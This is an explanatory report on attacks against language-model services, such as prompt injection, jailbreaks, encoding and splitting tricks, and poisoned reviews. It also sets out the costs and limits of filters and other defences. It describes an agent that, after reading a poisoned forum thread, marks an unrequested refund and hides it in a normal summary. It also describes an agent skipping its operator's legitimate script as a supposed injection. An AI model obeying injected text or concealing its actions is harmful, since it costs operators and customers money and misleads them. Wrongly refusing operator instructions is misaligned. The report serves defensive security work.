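# Defending Language Model Services Against Adversarial Inputs: Stronger Defences and Simple Filters

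## How language model services are attacked and where defences sit

A language model service is any product that passes people's requests to a large language model and then shows the result or acts on it, such as a shopping assistant, coding tool or email helper. A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An adversarial input is text or other content that someone writes to make the model, or a filter in front of it, behave against the wishes of the user or of the company running the service (the operator). Operators respond with deployment-level defences, which include any protection around or inside a model in service, from a rule on message length to a cap on how much money the model can move.

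These defences vary greatly in price, and it is not obvious that the expensive ones are worth the money. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the risks to language model applications. Its 2026 ranking puts prompt injection first and excessive agency (roughly, a model having too much power to act) third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

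### One refund request, step by step

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses a furniture retailer to illustrate a customer-service chatbot. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the $80 back. Ordinary code receives the message and looks up the returns policy and the order. It then joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved text and the customer's message into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation names a tool, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount, code outside the model runs the function and passes the result back. The model then writes the reply.

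The easiest way to attack the retailer's assistant is to send it a message as a customer. A prompt injection is an adversarial input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives the example of a message in which the sender tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and pay them $1,000. If the attack succeeds, the retailer loses the money, and other customers also lose if it affects their orders.

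Some users attack a service to get text from it rather than money. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to produce what its operator forbids. If the forbidden material is dangerous, it may harm people who never used the service. For a furniture shop, the result is more often an off-topic joke or an insult to the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this a "screenshot attack" because the damage comes from the press coverage.

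In OpenAI's design, the message goes through several checks before it reaches the refund tool. One small language model checks whether it is relevant, and another, with extra training, separates safe from unsafe messages. A moderation service flags hate, harassment and violence, and simple rules check for length, banned terms and text patterns. If the message is found unsafe, the system asks the customer to try again. By default, OpenAI's software kit runs such checks while the agent is already working and interrupts it if a check fails, so honest customers don't have to wait. That is fine for a draft reply, but a refund is harder to take back, so the operator has to hold the tool call until the checks finish.

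The second route of attack is through retrieved text, and here the victim may be the customer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads, without needing to talk to the assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate this risk as low for the retailer if the assistant retrieves only internal documents, because the attacker would be an employee the company could trace. That reasoning doesn't apply to product reviews, which strangers write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a shopper who asks an assistant to post a five-star review. An existing review contains a fake policy notice with instructions to post a one-star review but report that it gave five stars.

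Attacks of this kind can also move money. In a test case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a user asked a telecom agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a forum thread that someone had poisoned. The agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned a refund, and then returned a normal-looking summary.

An operator can scan retrieved text with an injection detector before the model reads it. A blunter remedy is to take away the model's tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule of thumb that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant summarising a public forum could not call a refund function.

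Both routes exist because the model has no strict separation between instructions and the material it processes. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an old web attack in which a database runs a visitor's form entry as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee, because they predict the next token from everything in the prompt. Operators can put tags around retrieved text, and model makers can train models to give the operator's instructions higher priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out.

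Such training can also make a model reject its operator's instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the output of a support agent that treated a customer-retention script in its operator's instructions as a prompt injection and skipped it. The agent still kept to a $500 limit on direct refunds and escalated an $899 claim to the billing department. A retailer that writes its refund limit only into the prompt is relying on the model to judge correctly which instructions to follow.

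The tool call is the operator's last chance to stop the attack before money moves. At that point, ordinary code can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it changes anything, whether staff can reverse the change, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. High-risk calls wait for a further check or a human.

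In *TACT-Bench*, a set of tests built around a simulated retail agent with 33 tools, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two checks at this point. The first applies fixed rules to the proposed arguments, the database and earlier tool results. It needs no model call, but it cannot catch a violation that shows only in the dialogue. The second is a language model that reads the policy and the whole conversation before it passes or blocks the call. If this verifier breaks down, the call goes through.

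The last place for a defence is the assistant's reply, which can leak data. An attacker can trick a customer into pasting a hostile prompt that makes the assistant fetch the customer's data and put it in a link or an image address. When the customer clicks the link, or the browser loads the image, the data reaches the attacker's server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this as a main risk for the retailer's chatbot. Useful checks on the reply include a filter for personal data and a rule that removes links to unknown sites.

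People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the name "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In the wording reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A buyer of "prompt injection protection" should therefore check which of the two the product covers.

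### The main attack families

False claims of permission are the simplest kind of attack, and probably the most natural one to try on a refund desk. The attacker says a manager approved the exception, a previous agent promised it, or the record is out of date. In one scenario from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, the simulated customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires.

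Role-play sets up a fictional character or scene where the usual restrictions supposedly do not apply. Encoding hides the request in a cipher or odd spelling that the model can decode but a pattern filter cannot match. A related trick splits the request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 scripted attacks from five families across ten customer-service domains, and splitting worked most consistently.

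In many-turn persuasion, the attacker spreads the attack over a conversation and adjusts it to each reply. The simulated attackers in *TACT-Bench* have an ordered list of tactics and move to the next one when the assistant resists. In one variant, the attacker first completes a separate, honest task, such as naming a registered person to collect an order, before making the forbidden request.

A program produces machine-optimised strings by repeatedly changing a text and keeping the changes that make the forbidden answer more likely. The result can look like gibberish. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists two forms of this search, one that optimises a suffix added to the request and one that evolves whole prompts. Indirect injection usually uses instructions hidden in documents, such as white or tiny text in a CV, a comment in a review, or a notice that imitates company policy.

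### What does not carry over from image and spam classifiers

Research on adversarial inputs developed around spam filters and image classifiers, and many of its best-known methods are poorly suited to text services. The classic attack on an image classifier changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The attacker can calculate that direction because pixel values are nearly continuous. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and replacing "lamp" with "refund" visibly changes the meaning. An attacker can use the same calculation to choose promising swaps, but then has to test them. The calculation also requires the model's internal weights, which most commercial services keep private, so the attacker must work on a substitute model and hope that the resulting string also works on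 the target.

Attackers also have less need to make their changes invisible. A cheating customer writes their own message and has to hide it only from the filter, though the author of a poisoned web page must also consider human readers. Stickers that fool a camera from several angles have no counterpart in a chat window. Poisoned training data is mostly a problem for whoever trains the model. A retailer renting a finished model faces this problem directly only when it trains something itself, such as a filter built from customer logs.

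Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones, and both tactics still work on text filters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly describe how a classifier that gives one yes-or-no verdict on whether a message concerns furniture may pass a message that joins a furniture question to an unrelated request. If the assistant accepts photographs of broken lamps, attackers can also use pixel attacks.

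### Threat models and what counts as success

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the retailer, the attacker might be a customer with a valid account who wants refunds the shop does not owe, sees only the assistant's replies, and is willing to spend an evening trying. *TACT-Bench* assumes a similar attacker, who can only talk to the assistant and cannot see the policy, the system prompt or the tool definitions. It also assumes that the tools and the database are trustworthy. An email assistant needs a different threat model. Its user already has full access to the mailbox and gains nothing by attacking the assistant, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe, so the threat comes from whoever sends the emails. A filter on the user's input would therefore do little to protect the assistant.

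Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed, but studies define success quite differently. Zhang had two language models grade the assistant's first reply from 0 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. The assistants in that study had no working tools and issued no refunds, so the rate measures only what they wrote.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, counted an attack as successful if the model partly complied, even after first refusing, and as failed if the model gave an empty answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* counted an attack as successful only if it triggered the harmful tool call and hid it from the user.

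Hashemi Rad and colleagues measure defenders more strictly. They count an episode as a failure if the agent calls a forbidden tool or the database does not end in the correct state. In many scenarios, the correct state includes a legitimate request that the simulated customer makes after giving up on the attack, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly. This measure is closer to what a shop cares about, but a 30 per cent failure rate does not mean that attackers got what they wanted 30 per cent of the time.

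### Five levels of defence

Surveys usually sort defences by where they sit. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, for example, separates defences in the prompt, the model and the system. An operator with a budget may find it more useful to sort them by cost, which gives five levels.

Level one is fixed rules, which compare text with conditions that someone wrote in advance and always give the same result for the same text. A rule might reject messages over 2,000 characters, block a reply containing something shaped like a card number, require a refund call to contain one order number and one amount, or limit each account to twenty messages an hour. These rules take only hours to write and add almost no delay. They work best where legitimate input has a narrow form, like an order number, and worst as lists of forbidden phrases because, as David C warns, an attacker can keep rephrasing.

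Level two is an off-the-shelf guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. Examples are OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's downloadable Llama Guard. Some guard models are small classifiers that give a probability for each category of harm. Others are language models that receive the conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then output "safe" or "unsafe"; the probability of "unsafe" is used as a score. A guard model requires an extra model call and adds some delay, but the operator doesn't have to train anything.

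A general moderation model is a weak defence for a refund desk because it is built to flag content such as hate, violence and harassment, and a polite lie about a manager's approval contains none of these.

A simple filter checks inputs or outputs using fixed rules or one off-the-shelf classifier, such as a guard model, and needs no training by the operator. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five light defences on small open models, including one that compares a prompt's meaning with that of known attacks and one that generates several answers and selects the safest. Generating several answers needs no training, but it multiplies the computation for every reply. Long, reasoning-heavy prompts got past all five defences.

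Level three is a classifier trained for the service. The operator collects its own traffic, has people label messages as hostile or harmless, and trains a model on the labels. The classifier can learn, for example, what refund fraud looks like at a particular shop. The operator pays for labelling, staff who can train and test models, and retraining when products, policies or attacks change.

Level four changes the main model or what it receives. Hardening means further training on attacks paired with the right responses. This requires access to the weights, so a retailer that rents its model can only choose a vendor that has already hardened it. Another option is to randomise the input. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, runs them all and goes with the majority. Machine-optimised attack strings tend to stop working after small changes, while ordinary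 sentences usually remain understandable despite a few typos. However, this also applies to attacks written in ordinary language, such as a lie about a manager's approval. Running ten copies also multiplies the model cost by roughly ten.

Level five limits what the model may do, on the assumption that some attack will get through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions (send a link to the last order, point to the password page) and never sees the result. In a looser design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. The forum thread in the telecom case could then have distorted the summary but not added a refund. A third design splits the work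 between a model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads such text but has no tools.

These designs take engineering time and remove features, since the assistant can no longer do whatever a customer asks. Human approval also belongs at this level, but tired reviewers approve things without checking them carefully.

Part of level five is a large exception to the ranking. Rebuilding an assistant around a fixed menu takes a lot of work, but a cap inside the refund function, or a check that the order belongs to the logged-in user, takes only a few lines of code. A shop can add either on the first day.

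### Scores, thresholds and blocked customers

Most classifiers at levels two and three return a score, say between 0 and 1, and the service blocks any message that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks, and the miss rate is the share of hostile requests that it lets through. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate, but never the reverse. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

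| Threshold | Attacks missed, out of 100 | Customers blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 4 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 stops 25 more attacks but also blocks 76 more customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the base rate, the share of all requests that are hostile. Real traffic usually contains far fewer attacks than a test set like this one, so most of the people a filter blocks may well be honest.

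The trade-off is worse for refunds than it would be for requests about weapons. The tactics in *TACT-Bench* include urgency, complaints about inconvenience, demands for a manager and claims that an earlier agent agreed. Honest customers with broken lamps write the same way, so their scores will overlap with the attackers' and no threshold will separate the two groups. A record of whether an earlier agent approved the refund would separate many of them.

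The miss rate also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each new attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of slipping past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 72 per cent (1 − 0.88¹⁰). That attempt would still have to work on the model and pass any check on the tool call. In practice attempts are not independent, since resending the same message to a fixed classifier changes nothing, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than chance. Even so, repeated attempts can improve an attacker's odds so much that limiting messages per account can help as much as a better classifier.

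The operator can also set different thresholds for different requests. A question about opening hours can go through at almost any score. If a message that would lead to an $800 refund gets the same score, the operator can send it to a member of staff for a review that takes a few minutes and can include looking up the order.

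## When the cost of a stronger defence is justified

A stronger defence costs money whether or not anyone attacks, and it often makes more mistakes on honest requests. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this trade-off as a short cost model. They argue that most companies do not need robust models, which an attacker cannot easily push into a wrong answer. They had classifiers such as fraud detectors and malware scanners in mind, so their cost model needs some changes to fit a chatbot.

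### A break-even model for robust classifiers

Suppose the furniture retailer uses a classifier to approve or reject refund claims. It decides a share A of honest claims correctly, and a share p of all claims are attacks. A robust version resists attacks but loses some accuracy, z. Every wrong decision costs the same amount, c. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, so its average cost per claim is

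c(1 − p)(1 − A) + cp

The first term covers mistakes on honest claims and the second covers attacks. In the authors' equation, the robust classifier gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets honest claims wrong, so its average cost is

c(1 − A + z)

The first expression multiplies out to c(1 − A + pA). The robust classifier is therefore cheaper only if

z < pA

In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy (1 per cent of 95), so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Over a million claims, the ordinary model makes 49,500 mistakes on honest claims and lets through all 10,000 attacks, for a total of 59,500 errors. A robust model with 94.05 per cent accuracy makes the same number. If only 100 claims in a million are attacks, the robust model can lose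 only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

In Raff and colleagues' formula, robustness saves c(pA − z) per claim. This saving grows with A, the ordinary model's accuracy, which implies that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate. Raff and colleagues write that it helps most when that model is least accurate.

A robust model also costs more to build. The authors put the extra computation for training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. Let D be the extra cost divided by the number of claims the classifier will handle. The two models then break even when

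c(1 − A + pA) = D + c(1 − A + z), so c = D/(pA − z)

The robust model is worth its extra cost if an error costs more than this. (The published equation has a minus sign before the cost of attacks on the robust model, where the derivation needs a plus. The paper's final result follows from the plus.) If robustness costs an extra $50,000 over a million claims, D is five cents. With the earlier figures of 95 per cent and 1 per cent, a robust model that loses half a percentage point of accuracy is worth its extra cost once an error costs more than about $11. If it loses 0.9 points, an error must cost more than $100, and if it loses 0.95 points or more, the model is never worth the extra cost.

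All of this depends heavily on the assumption that every error costs the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. An honest person who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court can make them. A criminal may already have laundered the money. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

z < rpA/(1 − p + rp)

In the example, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even when r is 10, and almost 48 points when r is 100. A company that wants to use the model should therefore put most of its effort into estimating what an attack costs.

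### Comparing two filters

Accuracy is an awkward measure for a filter because it lumps together missed attacks and blocked customers, and these rarely cost the same. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of guardrails against jailbreaks, keeps attack success rate, false positive rate and added response time apart. An operator can do the same with costs. Suppose a service gets N requests a month, of which H are hostile. A filter has miss rate m and false positive rate f, each successful attack does harm L, each blocked customer costs B, computation costs k per request, and engineering costs F per month. The monthly cost is

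HmL + (N − H)fB + Nk + F

Writing this for a simple filter (1) and a stronger defence (2) and setting the two equal gives the harm per successful attack above which the stronger defence pays:

L = [(N − H)(f₂ − f₁)B + N(k₂ − k₁) + F₂ − F₁] / [H(m₁ − m₂)]

The break-even harm per successful attack is the extra monthly cost divided by the number of extra attacks stopped each month. In an example with invented numbers, a service gets a million requests a month, 100 of them hostile. The stronger defence cuts the miss rate from 50 to 10 per cent, so it stops 40 more attacks. It costs an extra $20,000 a month in engineering and $1,000 in computation, and both defences block the same number of honest customers. The break-even harm is therefore $21,000 divided by 40, or $525 per successful attack. The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

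| Change to the example | Extra attacks stopped per month | Extra monthly cost | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $21,000 | $525 |
| The $20,000 is a one-off, spread over a year | 40 | $2,667 | $67 |
| The stronger defence blocks 1 point more of honest customers, at $5 each | 40 | $70,995 | $1,775 |
| 1,000 hostile requests a month | 400 | $21,000 | $53 |
| The stronger defence misses 40% | 10 | $21,000 | $2,100 |
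| Only 20% of attacks that pass the filter work on the model | 8 | $21,000 | $2,625 |

The stronger defence breaks even at a loss of $525 per false refund, so the retailer should not buy it to prevent false refunds on $80 lamps. It might be worth buying for $800 sofas, but a $500 cap in the refund function would keep each loss below the break-even. A cheap limit on what the model can do therefore makes the stronger defence less worthwhile.

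A lower false-positive rate can also justify the stronger defence. If the simple filter blocks 1 per cent of honest customers and the stronger one only 0.05 per cent, the stronger one avoids blocking about 9,500 customers a month. At $5 each, that is worth about $47,500, more than twice the extra cost, even if the stronger defence stops no additional attacks.

Computation is usually a small part of a defence's cost. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists the company's hosted content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the blocks in which AWS bills text. Filtering a million one-unit requests would therefore cost $150. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists a higher rate for its European cloud, about €0.26 per 1,000 units.

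Engineering is harder to budget because it may not stop at launch. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, the developers had to extend it to cover 15 kinds of attack, about five a month. An automated retraining system dealt with 14 of them. Before Sangfor had that system, its staff could handle at most three or four a month, so they would have fallen behind at this rate. For such a company, the table is too optimistic in listing engineering as a one-off.

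*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, gives a much more favourable estimate. It puts the cost of its defence at $1,100 to $5,500 a month for 100,000 queries. If an incident costs $10,000, the defence pays for itself by preventing one every two to nine months, and the paper concludes that it is worth having at virtually any scale. But the calculation assumes that the cost rises in exact proportion to traffic, which leaves out fixed engineering work, and it also leaves out citizens who are wrongly blocked. At a million queries a month, the upper estimate would be $55,000, so the defence would have to prevent 5.5 incidents a month, but the paper's table gives one. The paper also argues that enough incidents will occur because attacks on undefended systems succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but the number of incidents also depends on how many attacks are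 attempted.

### When most blocked requests are honest

The false positive rate matters so much because hostile requests are rare. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a million requests are hostile and a filter catches 90 per cent of them, or 900 attacks. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also blocks 9,990 honest requests, so only about 8 per cent of its blocks are real attacks. With a rate of 0.05 per cent, it blocks about 500 honest requests, and the share rises to about 64 per cent. In general, if d is the share of attacks caught, the share of blocks that are real attacks is

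pd/(pd + (1 − p)f)

With 100 hostile requests in a million, as in the $525 example, the two shares fall to about 1 and 15 per cent.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated the effect for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms are still real, so false alarms matter far more than missed attacks here. Axelsson worried that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will start to ignore them all. The retailer's staff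 could do the same if the filter sends them flagged refund claims.

When attacks are rare, most of the inputs a language model filter flags can be harmless. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two prompt-injection detectors that reached F1 scores above 0.98. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.) When one input in ten was an attack, 89 and 81 per cent of the detectors' flags were correct. They calculated that these figures would fall to 7.0 and 3.8 per cent if one input in 1,000 were an attack. When a vendor quotes an F1 score from a test set full of attacks, the buyer therefore learns little about how the filter will perform on ordinary traffic.

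*PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8 per cent of prompt injections at its default threshold and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of harmless inputs. The authors doubted that any model provider would want to block that much legitimate use. In a million requests that included 1,000 attacks, such a detector would stop 228 of the attacks and block about 30,000 harmless requests.

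A filter can be worth running even when most of its blocks are wrong. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the expected cost of acting on an alarm with that of ignoring it. In the example with a 1 per cent false positive rate, the filter blocks about 11 honest customers for every attack it stops, so blocking is worthwhile if an attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong block. If a wrong block costs $5, that threshold is about $55. With a 0.05 per cent false positive rate, it is under $3.

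Ulvila and Gaffney also considered ignoring every alarm and treating every session as an intrusion. For one detector, with a missed intrusion costing 500 times as much as a false alarm, ignoring every alarm was best when fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion. Treating every session as an intrusion was best when more than 0.71 per cent were. For a shop, this second policy would mean sending every refund claim to a member of staff and doing without the filter.

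An operator can also make false alarms less disruptive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes setting a waiting time before anyone acts on an alarm. Similarly, a shop could hold a flagged refund for a day and let the rest of the conversation continue.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the protected model's internal activity and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier that needs more computation. The complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic for refusal and needed 3.5 per cent of the computation of the company's previous-generation system. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19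 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

Refusals fall from 3,800 to 500 per million requests, and some of the 500 may be real attacks. A refund filter probably can't match this reduction, because honest complaints closely resemble fraudulent ones, and a retailer that rents its model couldn't build the probe.

False alarms become a bigger problem when an assistant uses tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that a service that screens every tool output sees far more harmless outputs than poisoned ones. If an honest task needs ten tool calls and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, almost 10 per cent of honest tasks will trigger at least one, not the 1 per cent an operator might expect.

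### Where the estimates can go wrong

The number of attacks is hard to measure. Raff and colleagues suggest labelling a random sample of decisions by hand to set a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. The sample must be large when attacks are rare. If staff read 3,000 random messages and find no attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share is below about 0.1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 per cent, the level in the $525 example, would require reading about 30,000 messages.

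The number of hostile requests also depends on the defence, although the formula treats it as fixed. If people learn that the retailer's assistant gives refunds to anyone who claims a manager's approval, 100 hostile requests a month may become 1,000, and the break-even harm falls from $525 to $53. A stronger defence may also send attackers to retailers with weaker ones. But some attackers will stay and look for its weak points. If they raise its miss rate from 10 to 40 per cent, the break-even harm rises to $2,100.

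When attackers can keep trying, a stronger filter can stop barely more of them than a weaker one. Suppose each of 100 attackers tries up to 50 times, stopping after one success, and the attempts are independent. A filter that misses 50 per cent of attempts stops practically nobody, and one that misses 10 per cent stops about one attacker in 200. The operator would have paid $21,000 for almost no extra protection, unless it also limited attempts per account.

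Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a successful attack normally costs the shop $50, but one in 10,000 exposes the customer database and costs $10 million. The average harm is then about $1,050, twice the break-even in the first row of the table, so the stronger defence is justified. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average is about $150 and the simple filter is the better choice. The simple filter lets through 50 attacks a month, so even at the higher rate the first disaster would take almost 17 years, on average, and the shop can't tell from its own records which rate applies.

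Average harm may be the wrong basis for choosing a defence, even when the operator knows the odds. Ulvila and Gaffney used single estimates of cost, including for critical systems where an intruder might launch a missile or shut down a power grid, and expected full probability distributions to give similar results. Using single estimates is reasonable for an organisation that can absorb the loss. A shop with $2 million in the bank can't absorb a $10 million loss, so it has good reason to pay more than the average harm to avoid ruin. It may do better to spend that money on removing the assistant's access to the database, which prevents this loss even when the filter fails.

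Raff and colleagues also say they assume every attack on a robust model fails, although their equation lets a few through at the ordinary error rate. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and their tests support this. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That result is close to Raff and colleagues' assumption, but this defence had far more funding than a typical retailer's would. If a robust model stopped only half of all attacks, it would need to be about 94.5 per cent accurate to break even in the original example, up from 94.05 per cent.

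The opposite assumption, that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, is also too strong. Raff and colleagues themselves cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. The headline figure for language models in SC Media's *LLM attacks take just 42 seconds on average, 20% of jailbreaks succeed* is lower. If only a fifth of the attacks that get past the retailer's filter work on the model, the break-even harm rises to $2,625. Both assumptions make the robust model look better than it is, so correcting them strengthens Raff and colleagues' advice against building one, although allowing for attacks that cost much more than ordinary mistakes weakens it.

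### Which threats are worth paying to stop

To show where a robust model might be justified, Raff and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker does and what the attacker knows. Poisoning means tampering with training data. Inversion means extracting private data from a model, and model stealing means copying the model. Evasion means changing an input so that the model gets it wrong.

| Attack | Attacker sees only outputs (black-box) | Attacker knows some details (gray-box) | Attacker knows everything (white-box) |
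|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, low likelihood | Realistic, medium likelihood | Impractical |

An attack is realistic if it has a reasonable chance of success and a robust model would be an important defence against it. It is solvable if other tools can deal with it, unrealistic if it is unlikely unless the company is negligent, and impractical if it requires so much information that it isn't worth the attacker's effort. The ratings in the table are subjective judgements about an average company. They were tested against eight reported cases, mostly from before language model assistants were common.

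The evasion row fits language models best, though its "low likelihood" is doubtful for a public chatbot. An outsider may need many careful queries to evade an image classifier, but a customer can try to trick a refund assistant just by typing a lie.

The white-box column fits language model services less well, because anyone can download an open-weight model or a guard model such as Llama Guard and practise attacks on it. The attacker still doesn't know the system prompt or the refund rules, but may not need them to get a message past the guard. Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because an attacker who can steal a company's model and data probably has easier ways to do damage, but downloading a public model requires no theft. They recognise a similar exception for antivirus software, which attackers can take apart on their own computers, and regard robust methods as one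 of the few workable remedies there.

Many data leaks can still fairly be called "solvable", but the solution is different. Differential privacy, the recommended defence for training data, adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person. It doesn't help when an assistant leaks a customer's order, because the assistant has to read the exact order to do its job. The service can prevent that leak by checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

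Indirect prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any row. It resembles poisoning because the attacker plants text and waits, but the text goes into a product review or an email rather than the training data. The reasons for calling poisoning unrealistic, such as the amount of data an attacker would have to change, don't apply to a single hostile review. Even so, the retailer may not need a robust model. Raff and colleagues prefer restrictions outside the model where these are enough, and an assistant that cannot issue refunds while it reads reviews is safe from this kind of theft whatever the miss rate.

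The authors make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other high-reward targets, and for companies whose models are built into other companies' products. These organisations face attackers who can spend heavily, or they pass their failures on to many customers. The authors advise them to assess the risks of each model, harden the most exposed ones and change the surrounding processes. Other companies should still plan for robustness in the long term, because once they have fixed their ordinary security problems, attacking the model may become the easiest way in.

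## What can and cannot be guaranteed

The break-even formula assumes that spending more can lower a filter's miss rate, but no amount of spending can lower it to zero if the filter has to classify text by its meaning and the attacker can write anything. Researchers have proved versions of this claim, each under its own assumptions. They have also proved some positive guarantees, but only for narrower properties, such as that an email cannot add a step to an assistant's plan.

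### Why no filter can always judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which check the form of a text (does it contain a banned word?), from semantic filters, which check what it means or does (is this code malware?). The paper's argument about semantic filters starts from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Being harmless is such a property, so no filter can correctly classify every program that a user might submit or a model might write.

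The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real systems, where memory and messages are finite, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard.

They also prove that, under two assumptions, a filter that sees only the output must permit either all texts of limited length or none. The first assumption is that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own answer. The second is that a forbidden text stays forbidden in transformed form if the reader knows how to reverse the transformation. For any harmless text, such as a delivery update, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into exactly that text. The filter cannot detect whether the user knows how to reverse the transformation, so it must forbid the harmless text too. The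 same reasoning applies to every other text.

A filter that reads the request as well as the reply might notice the instruction to encode the answer, and the paper acknowledges that its strict result does not cover such a filter. The assumption about the model was also doubtful in 2023, when models made many mistakes on such transformations, but a model that can run code comes much closer to meeting it.

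A user could get harmful content past a filter that judged every single message perfectly, by requesting harmless parts in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have honest uses. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different replies still lets a user extract any text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 replies, or about 33 days from one account limited to twenty messages an hour.

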